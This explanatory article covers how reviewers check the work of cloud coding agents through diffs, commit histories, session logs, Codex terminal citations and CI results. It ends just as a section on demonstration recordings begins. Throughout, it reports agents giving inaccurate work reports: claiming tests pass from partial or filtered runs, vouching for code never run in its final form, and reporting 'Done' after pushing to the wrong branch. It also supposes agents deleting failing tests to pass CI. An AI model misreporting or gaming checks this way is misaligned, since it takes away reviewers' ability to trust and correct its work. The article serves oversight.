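# Progress logs and evidence of work in asynchronous coding agent sessions

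## What does a cloud coding agent hand back when it finishes?

A cloud coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task unattended on a remote machine and returns a proposed change to the code. A developer describes the task in a few sentences, turns to other work, and later reviews the change along with the agent's summary, a log of the commands it ran, and sometimes screenshots or test results. Examples include Codex, which OpenAI launched in May 2025, and the Copilot cloud agent from GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code. A session is one run of the agent on one task, including any follow-up requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) gives 1 to 30 minutes as the usual time for a task, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* states a hard limit of 59 minutes per session.

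The agent returns its change in a form that programmers used long before agents. A project keeps its files and their history in a repository. A commit is a set of edits saved in that history with a short message. A branch is a separate line of commits, which lets someone work without touching the main code. A diff is the line-by-line difference between two versions. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes it as the difference between the branch that holds the new work and the branch that would receive it. A pull request is a proposed set of commits that a person reviews before merging it into the main code. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists separate tabs for the description and discussion, the commits, the automated checks, the diff, and the findings of automated code review.

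Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code and check whether it does what it should. The command that runs the suite prints the results as text and returns an exit code, a number from 0 to 255. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash command line, defines zero as success and any other value as failure. Some values have a fixed meaning, such as 127, which Bash returns when it can't find the command. A test run that ends in 127 therefore never started.

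Continuous integration (CI) is a service that runs a project's tests on a given commit, outside the agent's session. Microsoft's *Introduction* to CI describes it as automatically building and testing the software each time a developer commits a change. GitHub shows the results in the pull request.

### From the request to the final message

Suppose the import page on a developer's booking site rejects dates written with the day first, such as 31/12/2026. She gives the bug to a cloud coding agent and goes to a meeting. Afterwards she finds a pull request with three commits. The first adds a test for day-first dates, the second changes the function that parses them, and the third tidies the surrounding code. The agent's message reads, "Fixed; all 212 tests pass."

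If she had used Codex, the session would have followed the steps in OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. Codex creates a container, an isolated environment on a remote machine, and copies the repository into it at the chosen branch or commit. It then runs a setup script to install the packages the project needs. The script has internet access and can read stored passwords and keys. Codex removes these secrets before the agent starts, and by default it cuts off the agent's internet access, so a test that needs a live website or a password can fail even when the code is sound. The agent then runs terminal commands in a loop, edits files and tries to check its work. If the repository has an AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions for agents, the agent looks there for the project's test commands. At the end, Codex shows an answer and a diff, and the user can open a pull request or ask for more.

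Copilot's machine runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Copilot creates the branch, writes the commit messages and pushes the commits to GitHub.

"The agent" in these descriptions covers both the language model, which only produces text, and the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's commands and records their output. OpenAI's *Architecture* defines the harness as the part that runs the loop between model and tools and maintains the session.

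*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, details the loop run by the harness that underlies every version of Codex, including the cloud version. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something. A tool call for a terminal command contains the command and can also set the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command and stores the output as a separate entry, under the same identifier as the call. It adds both entries to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model stops calling tools and ends the turn with a closing message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

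In the date-parsing case, the test program would output a line such as "212 passed" and the harness would store it, while the model writes the sentence "all 212 tests pass". The loop that Bolin describes has no step that compares the two, so the turn would have ended the same way if the model had written that sentence without ever requesting a test run.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. Bolin treats this as memory management, but it also means that after a long session, the model may write its closing message from a condensed version of what happened earlier.

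### The records and who produces them

A reviewer rarely receives every kind of record for one change, and vendors differ in what they supply. The table lists the main kinds.

| Record | What it contains | Who or what produces it | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | The lines added and removed | Version-control software, by comparing files | The edits themselves |
| Commit history | The saved steps, in order, with their messages | Version-control software stores the steps; the model writes the messages | The wording, the grouping of edits and the moment of each commit |
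| Session log | The agent's messages, its commands and their output | The harness | Which commands run, what its own scripts print, and all the text that the model contributes |
| Work report | The agent's account of what it did, in the final message or the pull request description | The model | Everything |
| Terminal citations | Markers in the work report that point to numbered lines of command output | The model writes the markers; the harness stores the lines | Which lines it cites, and for which statement |
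| Demonstration recording | A screenshot or video of the software running | A capture tool that the model operates | What appears on screen, with what data, and when the recording starts and stops |
| CI result | Pass or fail for a particular commit | A service outside the session | The tests and the CI configuration, if it edits those files |

The diff is the most reliable of these for showing what changed, because software computes it from the files. It doesn't show what the agent ran. GitHub signs Copilot's commits, names the person who started the task as co-author, and links to the session log in each commit message. The signature is good evidence of where a commit came from, but the model still writes the description of the change, and the "Verified" badge doesn't show that a description such as "Fix date parsing" is accurate.

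Session logs also mix the model's statements with program output. Copilot's logs show the tools it used alongside what GitHub calls its "internal monologue". A reviewer who finds "the tests pass now" in a log has to check whether the test program printed it or the model wrote it, because only the program's output is a test result. Terminal citations, which OpenAI introduced with Codex as "verifiable evidence of its actions", are an attempt to link the model's statements to that output. Copilot also has a browser-control tool, Playwright, enabled by default, and tools like it can take the screenshots that serve as demonstration recordings.

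CI is the only entry in the table that comes from outside the session, so it is the natural check on a statement like "all 212 tests pass". With Copilot, though, the pull request may have no CI result when the reviewer opens it. GitHub explains in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that it treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so CI jobs wait until a person approves them. This is for security, because the jobs may have access to passwords and permissions. The approval step delays the test results, and in March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators remove it.

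The agent can also affect the CI result indirectly. The files that define the CI jobs usually sit in the same repository as the code, and GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in their folder. If an agent deletes a failing test, or removes it from the list of tests to run, it gets a genuine pass from an independent service. The diff would show the deletion, so reviewers have to read it together with the CI result.

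Even without any such edit, the agent's test run and the CI run can give different results. Copilot can run a project's tests in its own environment before it pushes, yet GitHub lists pushes that fail CI among the problems users report. The two runs happen on different machines, perhaps with different packages installed, so a pass on one is only fairly good evidence of a pass on the other.

### Recorded output and written account

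The model chooses which command to run, the harness records what the command printed, and the model then describes what the command showed. Most of what can go wrong with these records follows from that division of labour.

Suppose the log of the date-parsing session contains the line "212 passed", with an exit code of zero. The line is real output, but the project might have 240 tests, and the model might have run only one folder of them. A full run of a project with 212 tests could print the same line, so the reviewer would have to read the command above it and know how many tests the project has. The run might also have come before the third commit, in which case the result applies to an earlier version of the code than the one in the pull request. Vendors try to prevent these problems by instructing the model. OpenAI's published standing instructions for codex-1, the first model behind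 Codex, required it to run every check named in AGENTS.md after all code changes, even trivial edits. Such an instruction makes the right test run more likely, but the reviewer still needs the log to confirm that it took place.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) use "claim" for a single checkable statement within a report. The agent's five words contain at least two claims: that the bug is gone ("Fixed") and that the whole suite passes. The suite could pass while the bug remains, for example if the import page calls a different parsing function that no test covers. Yang and colleagues describe a real session with a similar problem. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one that the pull request tracked, so the requested change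 had not arrived. They call a claim unfaithful when the agent's own records contradict it or fail to support it. "Done" was unfaithful in this sense, although the agent had carried out every step behind it. The narrowest and most serious kind of unfaithful claim is a fabricated action, which the agent reports but never did.

People write inaccurate pull request descriptions too, and reviewers have always had to take some of what a colleague wrote on trust. But a developer who works with an AI assistant in an editor on her own machine sees commands fail, notices when the tests did not run, and usually writes the description herself. GitHub presents the move to the cloud as a gain in transparency, because Copilot's steps stay visible in commits and logs, whereas decisions made in an editor session vanish unless someone commits them. A cloud agent does leave more records, but the person reading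 them saw none of the work, and the model wrote the pull request description.

Yang and colleagues argue that under these conditions the work report often becomes the main account of what the agent changed and established. A developer may accept the change based on the report, and an agent that resumes the task later may read it without retracing the steps. Their description of how developers delegate relies on earlier research, but they provide their own evidence that the reports need checking. Of the 435 reports they sampled, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim. They built their catalogue of errors from conversations in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then conceded the point. In an unattended session, nobody can challenge a claim until the review, and a reviewer who reads only the report has little basis for doing so.

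Both vendors let users follow a session live, and OpenAI told users from the start that they must still review the code themselves before using it. But a developer who watches the whole session to see whether 212 tests really ran loses most of the benefit of delegating the task. Checking the records afterwards is more practical, and then it matters a good deal which of them the model wrote.

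## How do Codex's citations link a claim to terminal output?

Codex's terminal citations link a statement in its work report to lines of command output. OpenAI published the rules for these citations in an appendix to its Codex launch announcement. The appendix reproduces the system message for codex-1, the standing instructions that the model received with each user's request. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), a safety document from the same day, states that OpenAI also trained the model to cite its actions.

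### The two formats

A file citation has the form `【F:path†Lstart-Lend】`, where the path starts from the top folder of the repository and the two numbers give the first and last line. A terminal citation has the form `【chunk_id†Lstart-Lend】`, where `chunk_id` identifies a stored piece of terminal output, called a chunk, and the line numbers count from 1 within that chunk. The model can leave out the second number to cite a single line.

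In the date-parsing session, a sentence about the corrected function might end in `【F:imports/dates.py†L41-L58】`, and a sentence about the tests in `【7c41ae†L5】`.

The system message doesn't define a chunk, but it is probably the text that the terminal tool returns each time the model uses it. The best clue is *Codex system prompt*, an unofficial copy of Codex's instructions dated September 2025, which OpenAI has not confirmed. It contains the same citation rules and describes the terminal tool, which types characters into an open command line, waits for a set time (250 milliseconds unless the model asks for longer), and returns the text that has appeared.

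If so, one command can produce several chunks. The first lines of a ten-second test run would be in one chunk and the totals in a later one, unless the model had set a longer wait. A citation to the first chunk would then show that the test run had started, but not how it ended.

According to OpenAI, Codex's citations "link directly to" the files that the agent modified and the terminal commands that it ran. Two screenshots in the launch post show a task that fixed an error with special characters in file names. In one, a panel with the test file covers part of the page. In the other, a terminal panel shows one passing test, with the summary and the diff still visible behind it. The reader can compare the claim with the output on one screen, which is much quicker than searching a log of perhaps hundreds of commands.

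### The rules for citing

The system message requires a model that has browsed files or used the terminal to add citations to its final response "where relevant". When the task ends in a pull request, the model cites files in the summary section, which describes the code changes, and terminal output in the testing section. It should generally prefer file citations unless a clause depends directly on terminal output, such as test results. If the user only asked a question about the code, the model should cite the terminal only when it needed a command to verify the answer, for example to count lines.

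The model must also get the line numbers right, and it may not cite empty lines or earlier pull request diffs or comments. Nor may it use a git hash (the identifier of a commit) in place of a chunk identifier. That rule may exist because the chunk identifiers in the unofficial copy, such as the six-character `154bd0`, look much like shortened git hashes.

The cited text must also be "directly relevant" to the word or clause before the marker. This is a weaker requirement than support, because the line "212 passed" is relevant to the claim "all tests pass" even if the project has another 28 tests that nobody ran. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers who build on its models, includes a sample prompt with stricter wording, which allows only sources that "directly support the cited text".

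The unofficial copy gives a fuller template for the testing section. The model puts a symbol before each exact command and a terminal citation after it. The symbol is a tick for a pass, a cross for a failure, or a warning sign for a failure caused by a limitation of the environment. The model chooses the symbol, so a tick is part of the agent's account, and only the linked lines are recorded output. One of the two terminal citations in the template's own example is malformed, with no dagger and no starting line. That may be a copying error, but a model could make the same mistake.

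A separate part of the system message requires the model to run every check named in AGENTS.md after all code changes and to make a "best effort" to confirm that they pass. This is the only rule about the order of testing and editing. It applies only if the repository has an AGENTS.md file that names checks, and OpenAI notes that a user who is short of time can tell Codex to skip the tests. Without such a file, the model could obey every citation rule and still cite a test run from halfway through the session.

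### What a reviewer on GitHub loses

Codex puts the citations in its final response, and an explicit rule keeps them out of the body of the pull request message. The developer who delegated the task can therefore see them in Codex, but a colleague reviewing the pull request on GitHub won't find them in the description.

The colleague loses little from the missing file citations, because GitHub shows the diff. The missing terminal citations matter more, because the pull request doesn't include the output that Codex stored. He sees "all 212 tests pass" with no link to a test run. CI shows whether the tests pass on GitHub's machines, but not whether the agent ran them. If the project has no CI, he has to run the tests himself, ask the developer, or open the Codex task if he has access to it.

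Follow-up requests can make the description even less reliable. According to the unofficial copy, after a follow-up the model should reuse as much of the original pull request message as possible and edit it only for a meaningful change. If the developer asks for a small edit, the sentence about 212 passing tests could therefore stay in the description even if the agent ran no tests after the request. A dated link to the output would show that the tests ran before the edit, but the reviewer on GitHub has no link.

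### Three citations that resolve but don't support the claim

Suppose the developer opens the date-parsing task in Codex. The testing section reads: "✅ `pytest -q`: all 212 tests pass `【7c41ae†L1-L5】`". The link opens this chunk:

```text
1  $ pytest -q
2  ........................................................................ [ 33%]
3  ........................................................................ [ 67%]
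4  ....................................................................     [100%]
5  212 passed in 9.84s
```

Pytest is a program that runs tests written in Python, and each dot in its output stands for one passing test. If the project has 212 tests and the agent ran them after its third and last commit, the citation supports the claim. A citation resolves if the chunk exists and contains the cited lines. The three citations below all resolve, but none supports the claim.

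The first comes from a partial test run. The project has 240 tests, but the command on line 1, `pytest -q tests/web`, runs only the 212 in one folder. The model writes "All tests pass `【7c41ae†L5】`". The citation covers only line 5, so it leaves out the command that shows the run was partial. If the command were in an earlier chunk, the linked chunk wouldn't show it either.

Yang and colleagues describe a real session in which a test covered less than the report implied. An agent rebuilt a plugin, which then passed an initialization test in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A citation to that test would have linked to output showing a genuine pass.

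In the second case, the agent runs all 212 tests before its third and last commit. Suppose that commit renames the date function but misses one call that uses the old name. The import page is now broken, but the chunk is identical to the one above. Neither citation format has a field for a commit or a time, so the developer has to find the test run in the session log and check whether any edit came after it.

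In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol said its finished program for repairing repositories produced the required reports in both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. In the tasks where models built an agent from scratch, six final reports contained unsupported claims. In four of these, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

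Unlike the pytest output above, some output identifies the version it applies to. In another session studied by Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it listed an older commit. A reader who followed a citation to that result could have spotted the mismatch if she knew which commit contained the fix.

The third case involves filtered output. The agent cites line 2 of this chunk:

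```text
1  $ pytest -q | grep -o "[0-9]* passed"
2  212 passed
```

The project has 215 tests, and three of them failed. Pytest printed "3 failed, 212 passed in 9.91s", but the second half of the command discarded everything except the words that matched its pattern. The exit code doesn't show the failures either, because Bash by default returns the exit code of the last program in a pipeline, and that program succeeded when it found a match. The session log contains only the filtered text, because that is all the harness received. The developer can see from line 1 that the command used a filter, but she has to run the tests again to learn what it removed.

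Yang and colleagues found a similar case with Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting problems. The agent used a filter that kept only Biome's summary line, which gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied." It then told the user "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. They argue that if the report had displayed this line beside the claim, readers could have seen that it showed only that Biome had finished running, not that the code was clean.

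This is a good argument for citations, since even a citation that doesn't support its claim leads the reader to the evidence she needs to doubt it. But she has to know the tool, because someone new to Biome could easily take "No fixes applied" to mean that nothing needed fixing.

Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should name the version of the code it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. A Codex citation supplies the record. The template in the unofficial copy adds the exact command, which covers some of the conditions. The citation rules don't require the version or a list of what the agent left unchecked, both of which the developer would need in the first two cases.

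### Evidence of actions and review of the code

OpenAI's phrase "verifiable evidence of its actions" is consistent with its advice that users still review all the code, if "actions" is read literally. In the partial run, the citation is sound evidence that the agent ran 212 tests and that they passed, but it doesn't establish that all the tests pass, let alone that the code is correct.

The launch post goes further and claims that the citations let a user "trace each step taken during task completion". Citations can't do this alone, because the model picks which lines to cite and doesn't have to cite every command. It could cite its one successful test run and leave out two failed ones. Tracing every step requires the full log, which Codex also provides.

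In the safety document, OpenAI lists the citations with the log and the diff view under a heading about transparency and user review. It counts this review as a safeguard against coding mistakes and false claims of completion, and it also tried to reduce the false claims through training. On this account, the citations have the more modest role of helping someone who is already checking the work find the relevant lines faster.

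### How accurate are the citations?

There appears to be no published measurement of how often Codex's citations support the claims they follow. The safety document reports test results for harmful requests, hidden instructions in code and impossible tasks, but none for citations.

In its guide for developers, OpenAI gives reasons to expect errors in these citations. It says line ranges are harder for the model to cite than whole blocks of text, and recommends blocks as the default for most systems. It also warns that unfamiliar formats lead to more mistakes, especially on complex tasks, where the model spends most of its effort on the task itself. Codex's terminal citations use line ranges, and they come at the end of what may be a long and difficult session.

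The same guide advises developers to validate citations before displaying them. Its sample code finds markers by their format and extracts the identifier and line numbers, but doesn't check that the cited lines exist. The guide isn't about Codex and uses a different marker, so it doesn't show what checks Codex performs.

The nearest measurement is of a system that answers questions about code and cites files by line range. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) tested 1,080 of its responses by comparing each citation with the code retrieved for the model. The check flagged 8% of the responses. Some cited files that didn't exist, and others cited the right file with line numbers off by 10 to 50 lines. The other 92% had valid citations, but the model had written only 68% of those itself. For the rest, the software had added a citation pointing to the highest-ranked piece of retrieved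 code.

That check would catch an invented chunk identifier or a wrong line number. It would pass all three faulty citations in the date-parsing example, because it tests only whether the model was shown the cited text, not whether the text supports the claim.

A better measure for this purpose comes from research on AI systems that search for sources and write reports with references. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations whose source supports the statement:

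$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $S_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$ and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts the citations that support their statements, and the denominator counts all citations. The sound citation in the date-parsing example and the three faulty ones together give 1/4, although all four resolve.

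Applying this measure to Codex would take more work than applying it to web pages. To fill in $S$, someone would have to know how many tests the project has, when the agent made its last edit and what any filter removed, and the cited lines may show none of this. The measure also counts only the citations in the report, so leaving out a failed test run does not lower the agent's score.

### Does Codex still use them?

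The system message of May 2025 describes the first version of Codex, and later documentation contains little about the format. In June 2026, neither *Codex web*, OpenAI's overview of the cloud product, nor OpenAI's glossary of Codex terms mentioned citations. The glossary had more than 100 entries, including "diff" and "compaction", but none for a citation, a chunk or a terminal log.

This doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the feature, since the format was an instruction to the model and users never had to type it. The unofficial copy suggests the format was still in use in September 2025. It's unclear whether it still is, so a developer can't assume that a test claim in a current Codex task will link to its output.

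She can at least ask for the underlying facts. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* includes a recipe for fixing a bug with the terminal version of Codex. After the fix, the user asks Codex to run a code checker and "the smallest relevant test suite", and to report the commands and results. The model writes this reply too, so she would have to compare it with the log. The test run is also partial by design, so a pass would show that the tests closest to the change succeed but leave the rest of the project untested.

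## What do session logs and commit histories record?

If a work report doesn't cite terminal output, a reviewer who wants to check the claim "all 212 tests pass" has to find the test run in the session log. The reviewer then has to work out from the log and the commit history which version of the code the run tested.

### Following a Copilot session

Suppose the developer had given her date-parsing bug to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a panel, available from any page on the site, that lists her sessions. Clicking one opens its log, which updates as the agent works. GitHub's *View and manage agent sessions from issues and projects* describes another route, through the bug's entry in the project's issue tracker.

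She can also follow the session from a terminal with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program:

```text
gh agent-task view --repo monalisa/bookstore 123 --log --follow
```

The repository and number come from GitHub's example and identify pull request 123. The `--log` option prints the session log, and `--follow` streams new entries while the agent works. Since the output is text, she could save a copy or search it for the word "passed".

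A live view is useful mainly because she can step in. If Copilot starts rewriting the wrong function, she can type a correction below the log, and Copilot acts on it once its current tool call ends. She can also stop the session, but any commits Copilot has already pushed remain, so the branch may be left with half-finished work.

Since March 2026, the log has also shown when Copilot copies the repository and starts its firewall, along with the output of any steps the project defines for setting up the agent's machine. Developers previously had to look for that output in the more detailed GitHub Actions logs. If the output shows that a database package failed to install, the test program may have skipped every test that needs a database, even if the agent reports that "all tests pass."

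The same update changed how the log displays subagents, which are additional agents that Copilot starts for part of a task, such as studying the code before it makes changes. By default, the log now collapses each subagent's activity to show only what it is currently working on. A reader can expand the entry to see the full output. This keeps a long log readable, but it also hides the results of any tests a subagent ran, so a reviewer should expand these entries before concluding that no tests were run.

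### From a commit back to its session

A colleague who reviews the pull request will probably start from the commits. The third commit in the date-parsing session would look roughly like this:

```text
Author: Copilot

Tidy the date-parsing code

Co-authored-by: (the developer)
Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
```

The last two lines are trailers, labelled lines at the end of a commit message. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* introduced the second, so that a reviewer or later auditor can trace a commit to its full log.

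A commit's author line proves little on its own, because Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, lets anyone enter any name there. In the blog post *Copilot commit signing* (2025), a developer copied Copilot's author details from the history of a repository where it had been used, then made a commit that looked like Copilot's. The forgery had no "Verified" badge, but neither did Copilot's real commits, because Copilot couldn't sign them at the time. The developer had to turn off a rule requiring signed commits before accepting Copilot's work.

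Copilot has signed every commit since April 2026. A digital signature is a value computed from the commit's contents with a secret key, and it stops matching if anyone changes those contents. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) says the badge on signed commits gives confidence that the commit was "genuinely made by the agent and hasn't been tampered with". Git signs the message along with the code, so changing the log link in the message's trailers to point to a different session would also break the signature.

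However, the signature covers only the link to the log. The log is stored separately, and the reader relies on GitHub to keep it unaltered. The signature also doesn't show that the message is accurate. Similarly, the co-author line doesn't show that the person who started the task read any of the code.

Other vendors let users remove some of this trail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a session link to the commits and pull requests from its web sessions, but users can now turn this off. Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, is by default the sole author of its commits. Google (2026) added options to credit both Jules and the user, or only the user. If only the user is credited, a reviewer may not realise that an agent wrote the code, or that there is a session log to ask for.

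### What the steps add to the final diff

The final diff compares the code before and after the session, while the commit history preserves stages in between. In the date-parsing session, the first commit adds a test for day-first dates and the second changes the parsing function. A reviewer can run the new test on the first commit, where it should fail, and then on the second, where it should pass. The two results show that the test detects the bug and that the change makes it pass, and the reviewer doesn't have to trust anything the agent wrote. With only the final diff, the reviewer would need to undo the fix by hand to run the same check.

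The history can also contain edits that cancel each other out. Suppose the agent disables a slow test in one commit and restores it in a later one. The final diff shows neither change, but any run of the test suite between the two commits skipped a test that the reviewer would assume had run.

Separate commits also help when the last test run is out of date. If the session log shows that the tests last ran before the third commit, the reviewer can open that commit alone and judge how risky it is. For example, renaming a function is much more likely to break something than editing a comment.

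But the agent decides when to commit, so the history has gaps. A single commit may follow dozens of edits and several failed test runs. The order of commits can also mislead, because the agent could write the fix first and the test second, then commit them in reverse. The reviewer's before-and-after check would still work, but he would need the log to tell whether the agent had reproduced the bug before fixing it.

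Much of this disappears if someone squashes the commits, replacing several with one that has the same final content. When a person squashes a pull request while merging it on GitHub, the main branch receives one commit, but the pull request page still lists the originals. If the agent squashes before it pushes, the originals never reach GitHub, and the only remaining trace is the session log's record of the commands that created and combined them.

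Amending a commit replaces the latest commit with a revised version, which has the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work with fewer permission requests, blocks the agent from amending commits it did not make in the current session. This protects other people's work, but the agent can still rewrite commits it made during the session.

Squashing also discards the original signatures, since the combined commit is a new object and needs its own signature. The Agent-Logs-Url line is lost unless the new commit message includes it. Without it, a developer who finds a bug in the main branch a year later might have to search old pull requests for the session that caused the bug.

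The commit history is more useful when an agent keeps working after opening the pull request. Jules, Claude Code and Cursor's cloud agents can all push more commits in response to a failed CI run, though Cursor's agents stop after ten such attempts on a pull request. If the description hasn't changed, the commit dates show how much of the code is newer than it.

### Commands and reasoning in the log

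Google makes the difference between recorded output and the model's text unusually easy to see. Google's *Activities*, which documents how other programs can read a Jules session, gives every entry a time and an originator, such as "system" or "agent". A record of a command looks like this:

```json
{ "command": "npm test",
  "output": "All tests passed (42 passing)",
  "exitCode": 0 }
```

Sessions in Jules, Google's coding agent, record commands, messages and progress updates as separate types of entry. Only the record of a command, such as `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, contains program output and an exit code. Google's example of a message is "I've completed the unit tests." A progress update has a title, such as "Writing tests", and a short description, but an agent could post that update without writing any tests.

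Jules also records code changes as a patch, along with the ID of the commit it starts from. Each entry is timestamped, so a reader can check whether the tests ran before or after a recorded change. A Codex citation doesn't show that order.

Two kinds of entry are less informative than they look. A "plan approved" entry doesn't show that anyone read the plan. Jules presents a plan before it writes code, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that a timer approves the plan if the user navigates away. Google describes "session completed" as a successful finish, but the entry has no contents, so it doesn't show which checks Jules ran or how they turned out.

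Copilot's log also includes the model's thinking, which GitHub's documentation now calls "internal reasoning". Google made a similar promise when it launched Jules in May 2025, saying that users would never have to guess what code Jules was writing "or what it's thinking" (*Changelog*, 2025).

Displayed reasoning is weaker evidence than a logged command because the model writes it. A thought such as "only the date parser is affected" may explain why the agent never tested the import page, but it doesn't show that the page works.

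GitHub presents the log link as a way to understand why Copilot made a change. The reasoning displayed in the log can help explain this, which a list of commands rarely does. But nothing in the log confirms that the displayed reasoning led to the edit. The model could leave out a consideration that influenced it, or give an explanation that fits the change but didn't lead to it.

The model's written comments in a session log are most helpful when they contradict its report. If the model writes "three tests still fail, probably unrelated" and later reports success, the reviewer knows which test output to look for. The reviewer learns much less from the absence of such a comment, because the model doesn't have to write down every doubt.

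A reviewer can also ask another model to read the log. In June 2026, GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* announced a "Get agent logs" tool for Copilot Chat, GitHub's question-and-answer assistant. The tool retrieves the logs of Copilot's work on a pull request so the user can ask what changed, what Copilot validated, and why.

Asking Chat about a long log could save a lot of time, but its answer is another model-written account and could repeat an error from the agent's. If Chat relies on the agent's message instead of the test output, it may report that all 212 tests passed when the agent ran only some of them. A safer question is "Which test commands did the agent run, and what did each one print?" The reviewer can then look up those entries in the log.

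### Who can read the logs, and for how long

By default, anyone with access to the repository can view Copilot's cloud sessions, so the colleague reviewing the date-parsing fix can follow the link in a commit without asking the developer for access. Users can archive these sessions but can't delete them, so a developer can't erase the log of a session that went badly. GitHub calls the link in the commit "permanent", although *Managing agent sessions* doesn't give a retention period for the log behind it.

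Cursor's records are more limited. Cursor's *Capabilities* lists seven kinds of event that can appear on a run's dashboard, none of which records a test run. Three concern machine setup, two record whether the agent managed to open a pull request, one marks the upload of an artifact such as a screenshot or video, and one records a failed login to an external tool server.

The failed login is still worth checking, because Cursor skips that server's tools and lets the run continue. If an agent reports that it checked a fix against a database, but the dashboard shows that the login to the database tools failed, the reviewer has good reason to ask how the agent checked the fix.

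For the test run itself, the reviewer needs the transcript, which is Cursor's name for the full conversation with the agent. It includes tool calls "when available", so some transcripts may lack the commands he needs. Cursor's built-in diagnostics server lets team administrators fetch transcripts from the whole team, for repositories they can already open. Other members can fetch only their own, so a reviewer who isn't an administrator would have to ask the developer for the relevant part. Cursor notes that these conversations can include secrets, which is a fair reason for the limit.

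Access to a Claude Code session depends on the type of account. On Anthropic's business plans, a session can be private or visible to the whole organisation, and Anthropic checks by default that a recipient has access to the repository. On individual plans, a session can be private or public, meaning visible to anyone logged in to claude.ai, and the repository check is off by default. The person who started a session can follow it live from any device. Someone who opens a shared link sees the latest state, but the page doesn't update as the agent works.

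The table compares how long the records last. The Cursor row relies on *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, an exchange on Cursor's forum, so it is less certain than the others. The Claude Code periods come from Anthropic's *Data usage*, and the entry on deletion in Jules comes from Google's *Managing tasks and repos*.

| Agent | Can the user delete a session? | Stated retention period |
|---|---|---|
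| Copilot cloud agent | No, only archive it | None in GitHub's guide to managing sessions |
| Cursor cloud agents | No, only archive it | None; the forum reply says Cursor is working on limits |
| Claude Code on the web | Yes, permanently | 30 days as standard on business plans; on individual plans, 30 days, or five years if the user allows training on the data |
| Jules | Yes, permanently | None in Google's guide to managing tasks |

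A short retention period protects private data but makes later investigation harder. One Cursor customer on the forum wanted to delete everything after two weeks or a month because the agents might handle customer data. Under Anthropic's standard 30-day retention period, a commit could still contain a session link long after the log has been deleted. A team that expects to need the evidence should save the test command and its output elsewhere, such as in the pull request.

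Even a log that still exists may not cover all the work. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes three ways in which a cloud session can differ from the finished change:

- A developer can continue a session in her own terminal, but the terminal works on a copy. Anything the agent does there, including a last round of edits, is missing from the cloud log.
- Anthropic reclaims a session's machine after a period of inactivity. The conversation comes back when the user reopens the session, but commands that were still running do not. A test run could therefore appear in the log with a start and no result.
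- Before the agent pushes anything, the session's list of changed files includes the agent's own edits but leaves out changes made by commands it ran, such as a program that reformats code. After a push, the list leaves out anything newer than that push.

Anthropic automatically summarizes the conversation in long sessions, as OpenAI does in Codex. The original messages remain readable in the cloud session, but a copy continued in the terminal starts from the summary. The cloud session is therefore the better place to check an early test run.

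A Copilot session in one of GitHub's cloud sandboxes remains a single session with its full history when the user moves from a desk to a phone and then to a terminal, so the reviewer has only one log to read.

On 2 July 2026, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a way for companies to keep their own copy of session data. It is available to enterprise cloud customers whose employees use company-managed accounts. GitHub can continuously send the data to a system the company chooses, such as the software its security team uses to collect logs. The company can also request data through an API, but only from the last 48 hours. The data covers the cloud agent and Copilot in the terminal and in code editors.

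Streaming sends session data directly to the company, which gives administrators access to it and lets the company decide how long to keep it. Administrators could already let employees store local Copilot sessions in the cloud, but GitHub says that setting doesn't allow administrators to read those sessions.

GitHub lists prompts, responses and tool calls as examples of the streamed data, but it doesn't mention command output. A tool call would show that the agent asked to run `pytest -q`, but without the output, an auditor couldn't tell whether the tests passed, some failed, or pytest never started. A company that plans to rely on the stream should first run a test session and check that the stream includes command output.

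## What can screenshots and videos show about a change?

A session log can show that a test program printed "212 passed", but a developer who wants to know whether an import page works may prefer to see it in use. Some cloud coding agents make demonstration recordings, which are screenshots or videos of the running software. Hao, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions* that such images matter more when an agent did the work. The reviewer of an agent's pull request may be the first person to see the change run, whereas a person who attaches a screenshot to their own pull request has already seen it.

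### How the agent makes a recording

On 24 February 2026, Cursor announced agents that test the software they write and record the result on video (*Cloud Agents with Computer Use*). On the same day, Cognition announced that its coding agent, Devin, could test its work in a similar way (*Introducing Devin 2.2*).

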